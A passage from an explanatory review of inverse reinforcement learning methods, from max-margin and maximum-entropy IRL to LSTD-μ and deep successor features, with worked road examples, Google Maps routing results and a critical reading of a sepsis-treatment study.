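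The faster method did worse when the expert was poor. Syed tested three simulated drivers, each optimal for one feature and mediocre on the other two, and averaged the results over 10,000 random choices of the true weights.

| Expert | Expert's value | Multiplicative weights | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 9.83 | 8.84 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 8.76 | 7.26 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 9.74 | 8.12 |

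Both methods have the same guarantee. Syed suspects that the multiplicative-weights algorithm tends to improve even the features that don't determine the worst case, like the extra time in the example above, whereas a linear-programming solver can stop at any solution with the best worst-case performance.

### Learning from correct answers

A similar rule works for answering questions. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) study a learner that sees questions, each with one correct answer from an expert, and then has to answer new questions. A question may have many other correct answers, and the learner can give any of them. This setup resembles the supervised fine-tuning of a language model, which trains the model to give expert answers a high probability.

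Joshi and colleagues assume that the true reward, which marks each answer as right or wrong, belongs to a known finite set of candidates R. They show that maximum likelihood, the usual training rule, can still fail however much data there is. Suppose every question has the possible answers 0 and 1. One candidate reward accepts only 0, and the other accepts both. If the first is true, every demonstration is 0, which is consistent with both candidates. Maximum likelihood over all policies that are correct under some candidate then yields a policy that answers 0 on the questions in the data but may wrongly answer 1 on new ones.

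Their algorithm gives each candidate reward a weight, initially 1, and answers each question with the answer that has the most total weight behind it. In the example this is always 0, because both candidates accept it. The learner then sees the expert's answer, without finding out whether its own was right, and updates the weights:

- a candidate that rejects the expert's answer drops to 0;
- a candidate that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's doubles;
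- any other candidate keeps its weight.

The total weight never rises. The update doubles the weights of candidates for which only the expert's answer was acceptable and sets to 0 the weights of those for which only the learner's was. The second group weighed at least as much as the first, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the expert's. The true reward's weight never drops to 0, and it doubles whenever the learner is wrong. After M mistakes it is 2^M, which can't exceed the original total of |R|, so the learner makes at most log₂|R| mistakes. With a million candidates, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes.

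A candidate reward gains weight when the learner does worse than the expert under it, as in the multiplicative-weights algorithm. Joshi and colleagues learned of Syed and Schapire's method while preparing their paper. If adapted to this problem, Syed and Schapire's method would need a number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss. For Joshi and colleagues' method, the number grows as 1/ε if the expert is optimal, and as 1/ε² at worst.

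The work is theoretical so far. If the set R contains every reward that a neural network of a given size can represent, log₂|R| is at most 32 times the number of parameters. That is a manageable number of mistakes, but the algorithm stores a weight for every member of R, so its running time is exponential in the number of parameters.

### The least committed distribution

On the four roads, several mixtures match the expert exactly. One takes the fast road 70 per cent of the time and the slow road 30 per cent, and another is the max-margin mixture that favours the middle road. Abbeel and Ng's method has no rule for choosing between them, so the learner's mixture depends on which policies the loop happened to find. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) choose, from the probability distributions over paths that match the expert, the one with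 the greatest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference for any path beyond what matching requires.

For a task in which actions have certain outcomes, the resulting distribution has the form

P(τ) = exp(w · φ(τ)) / Z(w),

where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along path τ, and Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The weights that meet the matching requirement are also the ones that make the recorded paths most probable. The learner finds them by repeatedly moving w in the direction

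μ_E − Σ_τ P(τ) φ(τ),

the expert's average feature totals minus its own. When the two match, the direction is zero and learning stops. This is feature matching again, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee carries over.

There are too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the learner's average in two passes. A backward pass from the destination sums the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to continue from each state, which gives the probability of every action. A forward pass from the start then calculates how often the learner visits each state. If actions have uncertain outcomes, the exact calculation becomes intractable, so they use an approximation that assumes this randomness has little effect on behaviour.

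On the four roads, with each trip treated as a path, the method takes the fast road on 47 per cent of trips, the middle road on 31, the new road on 12 and the slow road on 10. This matches the expert's daily average of 0.7 for time and 0.3 for safety. But the weights are −0.88 for time and −2.38 for safety, as if the expert disliked both. The model has to make the new road unlikely because the expert never takes it, and a weighted sum can do that only by giving negative weights to time and safety, the features on which the new road does well. An expert who hadn't heard of the new road would produce the same data.

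On the original three roads, only the 70–30 mixture matches the expert's feature expectations. This mixture gives the middle road a probability of exactly zero, which no finite weights can produce, so both weights grow without limit. In practice, penalizing large weights or stopping early prevents this.

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to predict taxi drivers' routes. They recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network as an MDP with over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and used 22 features that counted miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. After removing trips that were too short, too noisy or went in circles, they trained on a fifth of the data and tested on 7,403 trips, giving each method the start and destination of each trip.

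| Method | Distance shared with the driver's route | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based model | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" attributes the weaker result of maximum margin planning to cases where no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This is normal for taxi drivers, who make mistakes and know things that aren't on the map. Maximum margin planning tries to find a reward that makes even an odd detour score better than every other route, whereas a probabilistic model can treat the detour as unlikely.

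The action-based model, which several Bayesian methods use, is also probabilistic. It gives a turn a higher probability when the best route after that turn is better. Suppose there are three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third, while the action-based model gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others, because it splits the probability equally at each fork.

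### Routes in Google Maps

Fifteen years later, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) compared these rules on a much larger problem, the worldwide road network, which has about 200 million states. The training data contained 110 million trips. Travellers weigh driving time against tolls, road surfaces and directness. Barnes (2023) notes in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* that these preferences vary with the vehicle and the region.

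A learned reward is more practical here than a learned policy. The correct turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy would have to cover every pair of junction and destination, while a reward needs only one number per road segment. Google can compute these numbers in advance and then find routes with an ordinary search.

Barnes and colleagues found that the earlier methods differ mainly in how far ahead they consider alternatives. Their own method, RHIP, assumes the traveller chooses among all possible routes for the first H steps and follows the single best route after that. With H = 0 it is maximum margin planning, provided the margin is built into the reward. With H = 1 it is the action-based model, and with no limit on H it is maximum entropy. The best setting was H = 10, which was slightly more accurate than maximum entropy and trained 70 per cent faster. They suggest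 that people may plan this way, comparing nearby routes in detail and approximating the rest.

The table shows the percentage of car trips in nine test cities for which the highest-reward route exactly matched the driver's. The simple reward has 3,900 weights worldwide. The second reward adds only a separate number for each road segment to the hand-tuned costs, and the third combines those numbers with a neural network.

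| Rule | Simple weighted sum | Number per segment | Number per segment and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4 | 48.5 | 46.8 |
| Action-based | 45.2 | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| Maximum entropy | 45.2 | 49.2 | 50.1 |
| RHIP | 45.5 | 49.3 | 50.3 |

The fastest route matched 40.3 per cent of the trips, and hand-tuned penalties on things like U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7. With the simple reward, maximum margin planning did no better than these penalties. The other three rules have similar results in every column, and moving from the first column to the second helped all four more than any change of rule did. RHIP beat the next-best method by 0.23 percentage points for cars (p = 0.051) and 0.18 for two-wheelers (p = 0.122). Neither difference meets the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, although Barnes and colleagues call both significant.

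The worldwide model has 360 million parameters and took 1.4 years of GPU time to train. It matched 49.6 per cent of car trips, compared with 42.8 per cent for the hand-tuned penalties. Barnes and colleagues report this as a relative improvement of 15.9 per cent. They also report a relative improvement of 24.1 per cent for two-wheelers in the test cities.

Some learned rewards don't reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, which is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large reward for the gated segment that cancelled the penalty for private roads. This improves the routes, but it doesn't mean that drivers prefer gated roads. Barnes and colleagues also expect some rewards to reflect leftover noise and poor routes in the data.

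### Closing the gap without solving for a reward

All the methods so far that plan over many steps, except the linear program, alternate between adjusting the weights and finding or simulating a policy for them. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, improve the policy directly. Like the projection method, they point the weights from the learner's feature expectations to the expert's:

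w = μ_E − μ(π).

Here, however, π is the current policy instead of a running mixture, and Jain and colleagues change it only slightly before recomputing w. Apart from the step size, this amounts to gradient descent on the squared distance between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's.

To update its policy, the learner trains a neural network to predict successor features ψ(s, a), the expected discounted sum of each feature after taking action a in state s. The value of an action under the current weights w is w · ψ(s, a), and the policy shifts towards actions with higher values.

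Suppose the learner starts by choosing each of the three roads a third of the time. Its feature expectations are (0.93, 0.93), so w = (0.47, −0.33). The fast road scores best and the slow road worst, so the learner moves some probability from the slow road to the fast one. As its feature expectations approach the expert's, w shrinks to zero, which leaves no final reward to interpret. The result is a single policy that makes a fresh 70–30 choice each day, so there is no list of policies to mix.

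Jain and colleagues also learn the features φ during the same training run. In their tests, the best features came from a network that compresses each state into a short list of numbers, which another network uses with the action to predict the next state. These features depend only on the state, so the demonstrations don't have to include the expert's actions. A video or motion-capture recording could in principle be enough. The matching inequality holds only for rewards that are weighted sums of the learned features. Jain and colleagues expect that features that distinguish many kinds of behaviour can express the expert's reward in this way, but they can't guarantee it.

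They tested the method on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, in which simulated bodies such as a cheetah and a four-legged robot learn to move. The learner got one 1,000-step demonstration that did not include the expert's actions, and a million steps of practice. Its return, averaged over the tasks and ten runs of each, was 16 per cent higher than that of competing methods. It beat behavioural cloning and IQ-Learn, a method that infers action-values directly, although both were given the expert's actions.

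The competing methods that train a separate network to distinguish the learner from the expert needed several tricks to keep training stable. When Jain and colleagues replaced the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm with an older, weaker one, those methods did considerably worse, while successor feature matching performed almost as well as before.

The million steps of practice are still a large requirement, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not make the trial-and-error search easier.

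## Estimating feature expectations from recorded data

In each round of Abbeel and Ng's loop, the learner chooses the weights and checks the margin using feature expectations it already has, including μ_E, which comes from the demonstrations. It then finds the best policy for the new weights and evaluates that policy. These two steps take the most computation, and they need the environment because they depend on what happens after actions the expert may never have taken.

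The usual way to evaluate a policy is with rollouts in a simulator. Klein (2013), in *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, explains that rollouts on a real machine would require putting it into any chosen state and handing control to a policy that may be very bad, without breaking anything and at a reasonable cost. A simulator avoids the breakage, but if it is inaccurate, more rollouts only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

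### Levels of access

Methods for learning from demonstrations differ in how much they need besides the demonstrations themselves:

- A simulator lets the learner try out any policy. The original loop was designed for this case, and successor feature matching also needs an environment to practise in.
- Known transition probabilities let the learner calculate what a policy would do without running it. Syed's linear program and maximum entropy IRL on a road network both work this way.
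- Exploratory data are recordings of somebody other than the expert, or of the expert behaving unusually. Klein suggests disturbing the expert at random during a demonstration, or asking the expert to act badly on purpose. Relative entropy IRL, which Boularias, Kober and Peters published in 2011, needs such data because it reweights trajectories recorded under another policy, such as a random one.
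- Expert transitions alone are enough for behavioural cloning. They are also enough for a few IRL methods, including one by Klein, Geist and colleagues, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, which turns the search for weights into a classification problem and needs a heuristic to manage without other data.

*Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) uses "truly batch" for the case where the learner has only recorded expert transitions, with no simulator, no known dynamics and no way to collect more data. The learner also can't ask the expert further questions, as DAGGER requires. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) call the same setting "strictly batch". "Batch" alone usually means only that the dataset is fixed, and such a dataset may contain plenty of exploration. Both groups have medicine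 in mind, where a hospital's records show what doctors did for thousands of patients, but nobody can try a half-trained treatment policy on new patients.

Averaging the expert's recorded trajectories estimates the expert's feature expectations, but not those of any other policy. If a candidate policy chooses the expert's action in 95 per cent of steps, and the disagreements are independent, it would match all of a 100-step recording only about 0.6 per cent of the time. After the first disagreement, the recording continues from the expert's action, so it doesn't show where the candidate's action would have led.

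The learner therefore needs off-policy evaluation, which estimates how one policy would behave from data that another policy produced. The learner can fit a model of the environment to the recordings and run the candidate policy in it, but the model's errors carry over into the estimate. It can also use importance sampling, which gives more weight to recordings that the candidate would have been likely to produce. Those estimates vary a lot from one dataset to the next because a few recordings get most of the weight. Jarrett and colleagues argue that adapting apprenticeship learning to expert-only data relies heavily on off-policy evaluation or a learned model, which can be indirect and inefficient.

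### The Bellman equation for feature expectations

A third way avoids both a model and whole trajectories. Let μ(s, a) be the successor features of a policy π, the same quantity as ψ(s, a) in the previous section. The first term of this discounted sum is φ(s, a). Everything after it is the same kind of sum, one step later and starting from the next state s′, so

μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ E[μ(s′, π(s′))].

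If π chooses actions at random, we also average over the action it chooses in s′. Averaging μ(s, a) over the starting states and the policy's first actions gives μ(π), the list of totals that the loop uses.

For a single feature i, the equation is

μ_i(s, a) = φ_i(s, a) + γ E[μ_i(s′, π(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for an action-value with the feature φ_i as the reward, so each component of μ is the action-value function for one feature. Any method that estimates action-values from recorded data can therefore estimate feature expectations by treating each feature in turn as the reward.

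On the two-lane road, the driver who always keeps right had μ = (10, 0) from the right lane and (9, 1) from the left. If this driver moves left once and then keeps right again, the feature expectations are (1, 0) + 0.9 × (9, 1) = (9.1, 0.9). With rewards of 1 for the right lane and 0 for the left, this gives the action-value of 9.1 calculated earlier. With rewards of 1 and 0.9, it gives 9.91, and we don't have to evaluate the policy again.

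If the transition probabilities are known, the equation has an exact solution, μ_i = (I − γ P_π)⁻¹ φ_i, where P_π is the transition matrix under the policy. Without them, the learner has to use recorded transitions in place of the average over s′.

### LSTD-μ

Klein, Geist and Pietquin estimated feature expectations from recorded data in *Batch, Off-policy and Model-free Apprenticeship Learning* (2011). Their method, LSTD-μ, is named after least-squares temporal differences, an established family of methods for estimating values. It is based directly on LSTDQ, which Lagoudakis and Parr introduced in *Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (2003) to estimate action-values.

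LSTD-μ approximates feature expectations by a weighted sum of p basis functions. These are numbers h(s, a) that describe a state and action, and they can be the reward features themselves. The estimate is

μ̂(s, a) = Cᵀ h(s, a),

where C is a table of coefficients with p rows and one column for each of the k features. For a recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, the Bellman equation then requires

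Cᵀ h(s, a) ≈ φ(s, a) + γ Cᵀ h(s′, π(s′)).

Usually no C satisfies this for every transition. LSTD-μ chooses the C for which the errors, each multiplied by h(s, a), add up to zero over the whole dataset. Collecting the terms that contain C gives the linear system A C = B, with

A = Σ h(s, a) [h(s, a) − γ h(s′, π(s′))]ᵀ,

B = Σ h(s, a) φ(s, a)ᵀ.

Both sums run over the recorded transitions. The solution is C = (A + λI)⁻¹ B, where the small number λ keeps the inversion stable.

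A recorded transition shows how the environment responded to action a, regardless of which policy chose it. The candidate policy affects the estimate only through π(s′), the action it would take next, which the learner can look up without running the policy. The same recordings can therefore be used to evaluate every candidate in the loop, with only A changing. All k features share the same A, so each candidate requires only one matrix inversion. With 100 basis functions, the matrix is 100 by 100, however many transitions the dataset contains.

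Two recorded steps are enough to evaluate the driver who keeps right: one in which somebody stays in the right lane, and one in which somebody moves there from the left. With one basis function for each step, A has the rows (0.1, 0) and (−0.9, 1), and B has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Without regularisation, the rows of C are (10, 0) and (9, 1), which are the correct feature expectations. The two steps can come from different drivers on different days, whereas Monte Carlo averaging needs long unbroken trajectories even to evaluate the expert.

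This example gives the exact answer because the basis functions can represent it. When they can't, the estimate is biased towards transitions that are common in the data, as Lagoudakis and Parr note. If a candidate policy spends most of its time in states that are rare in the recordings, the fit is worst in the states that matter most for evaluating it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, still lists the bias of such projected solutions among the limits of offline IRL.

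Recent papers still use close relatives of LSTD-μ. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) fits a matrix M that predicts the next step's features from the current ones, then computes (I − γM)⁻¹ φ(s, a). Without regularisation, this is algebraically the same as LSTD-μ with the features as basis functions. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) instead trains a neural network to satisfy the same Bellman equation on a fixed dataset.

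### Finding policies from the same recordings

LSTD-μ replaces the evaluation step, but the learner still has to find a good policy for each new w. Klein pairs it with least-squares policy iteration (LSPI), Lagoudakis and Parr's method for that task. LSPI estimates the action-values of its current policy with LSTDQ, switches to the action with the highest estimate in each state, and repeats. A round of the batch loop then goes as follows:

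1. Attach the reward w · φ(s, a) to every recorded transition.
2. Run LSPI on these transitions to get a policy.
3. Estimate the policy's feature expectations with LSTD-μ.
4. Compare them with μ_E and update w, as in the original loop.

No step needs a simulator. Klein tested the combination on balancing an inverted pendulum. The expert was a policy that LSPI had learned from a reward that was negative when the pendulum fell and zero otherwise. The expert supplied 100 transitions, or ten seconds of data. The exploratory data came from a random policy, run repeatedly from near the upright position until the pendulum fell. Klein varied the amount of this data up to about 3,000 transitions and ran the experiment 100 times. He scored each learned policy by the number of steps it kept the pendulum up, to a maximum of 3,000.

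For comparison, Klein ran the same loop with LSTD-μ replaced by enough simulator rollouts to make the sampling error negligible. The two versions behaved alike at every dataset size, failing when there were too few random transitions and succeeding when there were enough. Klein concludes that LSPI is the bottleneck, and that a dataset large enough for LSPI to find a good policy is also large enough for LSTD-μ to evaluate that policy.

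We might expect this because LSPI needs accurate action-values for a whole series of policies, while LSTD-μ evaluates only the last one. The test used the same basis functions for both methods, so w · μ̂(s, a) is exactly the action-value that LSTDQ would estimate for the reward w · φ. This argument isn't a proof, because LSTD-μ has to estimate each feature's expectation accurately, whereas errors in different features can cancel in an action-value.

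The result also depends on the random data. A pendulum released near the top soon passes through many of the positions that matter, and Klein notes that the random policy represented its dynamics well. Random steering on a highway, however, would mostly produce recordings of crashes. The 100 expert transitions weren't enough by themselves, so the experiment supports LSTD-μ with exploratory data but provides little evidence about the truly batch setting.

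### An action the expert never takes

Suppose a delivery van keeps returning to the same junction. The expert always turns left there, onto the main road, which leads back to the junction. The candidate policy turns right. The feature is 1 on the main road and 0 at the junction, and γ is 0.9. With one indicator as the basis function for each combination of state and action, and one recording of each expert transition, the matrix A is:

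| | Junction, left | Junction, right | Main road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, left | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Junction, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Main road | 0 | −0.9 | 1 |

The middle row is all zeros because no recorded transition starts with a right turn. A therefore has no inverse. Written out, the system says that

- μ(junction, left) = 0.9 μ(main road),
- μ(main road) = 1 + 0.9 μ(junction, right), and
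- 0 = 0.

Any value of μ(junction, right) fits the data. The true value could be 0, if the right turn leads to a dead end, or as much as 9, if it leads to a stretch of main road that never returns to the junction. As long as the expert always turns left, more demonstrations only repeat the first and third rows.

Lagoudakis and Parr point out that A doesn't have full rank until the learner has processed enough samples, and suggest two remedies. One is to add a small multiple of the identity matrix, the λI in LSTD-μ. The middle row then becomes λ μ(junction, right) = 0, so the estimate is 0 for every positive λ. The other is to invert A by singular value decomposition, which picks the smallest solution that fits. Here that gives about −0.66, which is impossible because the feature is never negative. Both remedies let the calculation run without an error, but neither estimate contains any information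 about the road on the right.

The consequences are worse for a feature such as collisions. The expert never crashes, so B contains only zeros for this feature, and both remedies give an estimate of 0 collisions for every policy. If the right turn leads into a wall, the candidate still appears as safe as the expert. Collisions never get any weight because the estimates for the candidate and the expert never differ.

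LSPI has the same gap in its data. With the λI remedy, the estimated action-value of turning right is 0 whatever the weights are. If the current weights penalize the main road, turning left has a negative value, so LSPI picks the right turn because the data contain no evidence against it.

Smoother basis functions, which similar states and actions share, can fill the row of zeros. The estimate for the right turn then comes from the states and actions that share its basis functions, so its accuracy depends on how similar they really are to the right turn.

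Lee and colleagues tested LSTD-μ on expert-only data from 17,898 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The task was to choose one of five dose levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. The learned policy chose the clinicians' dose 39 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random choice. The loop started from an imitation policy that matched the clinicians 80 per cent of the time, so running it roughly halved the agreement. A neural estimator with the same starting point reached 79 per cent. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee and colleagues say they paired LSTD-μ with LSPI, so the policy search may account for part of the failure, as it did on the pendulum.

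They attribute the poor result to the narrow range of states and actions in the data. They also warn that a loop of this kind can diverge, because it never runs a policy and so has no true feature expectations to correct its estimates. The stopping test can also stop the loop too early, because if the estimated distance to μ_E is ε but the estimate of the candidate's feature expectations is off by e, the true distance can be as large as ε + e.

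## Deep successor features with an imitation warm start

LSTD-μ represents feature expectations as a weighted sum of hand-chosen basis functions. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* replaces this sum with a neural network and learns the reward features from the demonstrations. It keeps the max-margin loop but starts it from a policy that already imitates the expert.

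### A network for feature expectations

The deep successor feature network, or DSFN, takes a state and an action and outputs μ_θ(s, a), an estimate of a candidate policy's feature expectations. Here θ stands for the network's parameters. Lee and colleagues train it by temporal-difference learning, which moves each estimate towards a target that includes the estimate for the next step. For a recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, the target is

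y = φ(s, a) + γ E[μ_θ(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action the candidate policy would take in s′. If the trajectory ends at s′, the target is just φ(s, a). Training minimises the average of ‖μ_θ(s, a) − y‖² over the recorded transitions. This is the Bellman equation for feature expectations again, with one recorded next state in place of the average over all possible ones.

Suppose γ = 0.9 for the driver who keeps right on the two-lane road, and the network starts with outputs of 0 and fits each set of targets exactly before computing the next. The right-lane total for staying right is 1 after the first round, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third. It comes within 10 per cent of the correct value, 10, after 22 rounds. At γ = 0.99, where the correct value is 100, this takes 230 rounds. Errors spread in the same way, so if the estimate for the next step is too high by 1, the target for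 this step is too high by γ.

The training procedure comes from the deep Q-network (DQN), a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a neural network to estimate action-values. DSFN evaluates a given policy instead of searching for the best one, so its training target uses the action that policy would take in the next state, rather than the action with the highest estimated value. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 64 units, but it must be retrained for every candidate policy.

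### Features and a first policy from imitation

The features and the starting policy both come from a second network, trained by what Lee and colleagues call transition-regularised imitation learning (TRIL). The network takes a state and makes two predictions, the expert's action and the next state. Both use the same hidden layers. For each recorded transition, the loss is

cross-entropy(a, π₀(s)) + λ ‖T(s, a) − s′‖²,

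where π₀(s) is the predicted distribution over actions, T(s, a) is the predicted next state, and λ sets how much the next-state prediction counts. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for a classifier, and it is large when the network gives the expert's action a low probability.

Without the second term, this would be ordinary behavioural cloning. Successive records of the same patient or pendulum are very similar, so a plain classifier tends to memorise them. Also predicting the next state forces the hidden layers to represent how the environment changes, which makes memorising harder. In the sepsis study below, this raised the share of correctly predicted actions from 29 to 80 per cent.

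Lee and colleagues use the trained network's action predictor as the starting policy π₀ and the activations of its shared hidden layers as the state features φ(s). To get φ(s, a), they append one number per action to φ(s), which is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. The network has also learned a model of the environment, but they don't use it as a simulator because, on the sepsis data, its errors would build up too quickly over a whole trajectory.

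The appended numbers limit what the reward can express. Any weighted sum of these features has the form

R(s, a) = u · φ(s) + v_a,

where u holds the weights on the state features and v_a is the weight on action a. The difference in reward between two actions is then the same in every state. Such a reward can't directly pay for a drug only when a patient's blood pressure is low. The best policy may still give the drug only to those patients, but it has to do so because of what the drug does to later states.

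### The loop and its stopping rules

Each round of the loop works as follows, with the expert's totals μ_E estimated once from the demonstrations:

1. Train DSFN on the demonstrations to estimate the current policy's feature expectations.
2. Find the weights that minimise ‖w‖² subject to w · μ_j ≤ w · μ_E − 1 for every policy j found so far.
3. Attach the reward w · φ(s, a) to the recorded transitions and train a DQN on them to get the next policy.

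Step 2 is the support vector form of the max-margin problem. An earlier version of the paper has +1 instead of −1 in the constraint. The zero vector satisfies that constraint, and no vector is shorter, so the program would return a reward of zero in every round. The +1 is probably a misprint, because every policy is optimal under a zero reward, so the later rounds could hardly have produced policies that match the expert.

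The loop stops when the estimated distance between μ_E and the latest policy's feature expectations falls below a threshold. This test is stricter than Abbeel and Ng's, which uses the closest mixture of policies instead of the latest one. The loop may never stop for an expert like the three-roads driver, who alternates between roads in a way no single optimal policy reproduces.

Lee and colleagues therefore also stop the loop when the latest policy predicts the expert's actions well enough on held-out demonstrations. In the earlier version, the control experiments stopped when this accuracy changed by less than 5 per cent between rounds, when the distance fell to 0.1, or after ten rounds. The loop usually needed fewer than five rounds.

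Checking the learner's actions against the expert's is a sensible precaution when the estimated feature expectations may be wrong. Abbeel and Ng's loop doesn't make this check, so close agreement would be evidence that the reward works. Here the loop can stop at a policy because it agrees with the expert, so a high agreement score is partly a result of that choice and is weaker evidence for the reward.

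### Why a random first policy fails

With a simulator, the loop can start from any policy. Even if the first policy is random and performs badly, rollouts can estimate its feature expectations, and their difference from μ_E gives useful first weights. A poor start adds a few rounds at worst.

When the only data are expert recordings, the accuracy of the estimated μ depends on the starting policy. DSFN's target for a recorded step includes μ_θ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the candidate policy chooses in s′. If the data contain no example of a′ in a state like s′, no target corrects that output. LSTD-μ had a row of zeros in this situation. A neural network instead extrapolates from other states and actions, and the temporal-difference targets pass the extrapolated value back to earlier steps. The loop then chooses reward weights using a wrong μ, and the DQN trains on those weights with the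 same gap in its data, so the next policy may be even further from the recordings.

A rough calculation shows how much a warm start helps. A policy that picks one of five doses at random agrees with the clinician in 20 per cent of steps. If agreements are independent, it matches the recorded doses for an average of 0.25 steps before the first disagreement. A policy that agrees 80 per cent of the time matches them for an average of four steps, 16 times as many, but the sepsis trajectories have up to 20 steps. After the first disagreement, the estimate depends on other clinicians having chosen the same dose as the policy for similar patients.

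On the sepsis data, the loop didn't converge without TRIL. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the starting policy is essential, which fits the argument above. But removing TRIL may also have removed the learned features, so the test doesn't clearly separate their effect from that of the starting policy.

### Three control tasks

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on three small simulated tasks. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In Cart-Pole, the learner has to balance a pole on a moving cart, and in Acrobot it has to swing a two-link arm up to a given height. The states have two, four and six variables respectively, and each task has two or three actions.

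The expert was a DQN with full access to the simulator. It produced 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 episodes of demonstrations, which were all the learners received. Lee and colleagues then ran each learned policy in the simulator and added up the task's true reward. They repeated the experiment five times.

DSFN beat LSTD-μ and SCIRL, a method that learns the reward by training a classifier, on every task and with every amount of data. It came close to the expert with about a tenth as many demonstrations. All the methods started from the same TRIL policy and features, so the advantage doesn't come from the warm start alone. Hand-built basis functions didn't improve the two linear methods. Lee and colleagues think that so few demonstrations don't determine the solution of LSTD-μ's equations.

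These results are the strongest evidence that DSFN can learn to act well, because the policies were actually run and were scored by the true reward. But TRIL alone did about as well, so the results don't show that learning a reward improved the policy. They also don't show whether DSFN found the right reward. The expert was trained on a known reward, so the learned reward could have been compared with it directly, but Lee and colleagues say that recovering it was not their aim.

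DSFN did less well in a later test by Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020). *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* reports running DSFN's public code on Cart-Pole, Acrobot, a lunar landing task and an Atari game, with 1 to 15 demonstrations and 50 repeats of each experiment. DSFN was less consistent than methods designed for fixed data from the start, including plain behavioural cloning. Jarrett and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they gave all the methods networks of the same size.

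### Sepsis treatment

The main test was the sepsis study in which LSTD-μ did poorly. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure, which doctors may treat with drugs called vasopressors. Lee and colleagues used the records of the 17,898 patients from MIMIC-III, a public hospital database. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, up to 20 per patient, and described each step with 46 features such as heart rate, laboratory results and other treatments. The action was the vasopressor dose, either zero or one of four ranges, each covering a quarter of the non-zero doses.

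Nobody could run the learned policies on patients, so the score measures how often a policy chose the same dose range as the clinician. The right-hand column shows how often the clinician's choice was among a method's top three choices. Lee and colleagues report uncertainties of 1 to 6 percentage points for these figures.

| Method | Same dose as clinician | In top three |
|---|---|---|
| TRIL (imitation only) | 80% | 91% |
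| DSFN | 79% | 90% |
| LSTD-μ | 39% | 69% |
| SCIRL | 36% | 61% |
| Imitation without next-state prediction | 29% | 58% |
| Random | 20% | 49% |

DSFN's reward step added no matching accuracy, since DSFN started from a policy that scored 80 per cent and ended at 79. Lee and colleagues emphasise that DSFN beat the other IRL methods by about 40 percentage points, even though those methods also started from TRIL.

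A random choice is also a weak baseline, because clinicians don't use the five dose ranges equally often. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) notes that many patients with sepsis don't have low blood pressure and so don't need vasopressors. Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, studied similar patients from MIMIC-III, using the same four-hour steps and method of dividing doses. The clinicians gave no vasopressor about 85 per cent of the time. The figure is 86 per cent when calculated from counts for another sepsis dataset in *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023).

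If Lee and colleagues' data are similar, a rule that never gives a vasopressor would match the clinicians more often than any method in the table. LSTD-μ agreed with the clinicians only 39 per cent of the time, so its policy would then have prescribed a vasopressor that they withheld in at least 46 per cent of all steps. DSFN's large lead would mainly reflect how badly the other methods failed.

The random policy's score suggests a more favourable reading. Three different doses picked at random would include the clinician's dose 60 per cent of the time, but the table gives 49 per cent, which is what three independent draws produce (1 − 0.8³ = 0.488). The scores may therefore come from actions sampled from each policy's probabilities, not from its most likely action. The comparable baseline would then ignore the patient and draw each dose at its overall frequency. With 85 per cent zeros, this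 baseline matches the clinician about 73 per cent of the time. DSFN would beat it by 6 points, compared with 59 points over a uniformly random choice.

Jarrett and colleagues found a similar result for other decisions in MIMIC-III. When clinicians chose among four combinations of antibiotics and ventilator support, DSFN matched their choices 68.2 per cent of the time, compared with 69.6 per cent for behavioural cloning and 72.0 per cent for Jarrett and colleagues' own method.

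### Whether the reward is worth having

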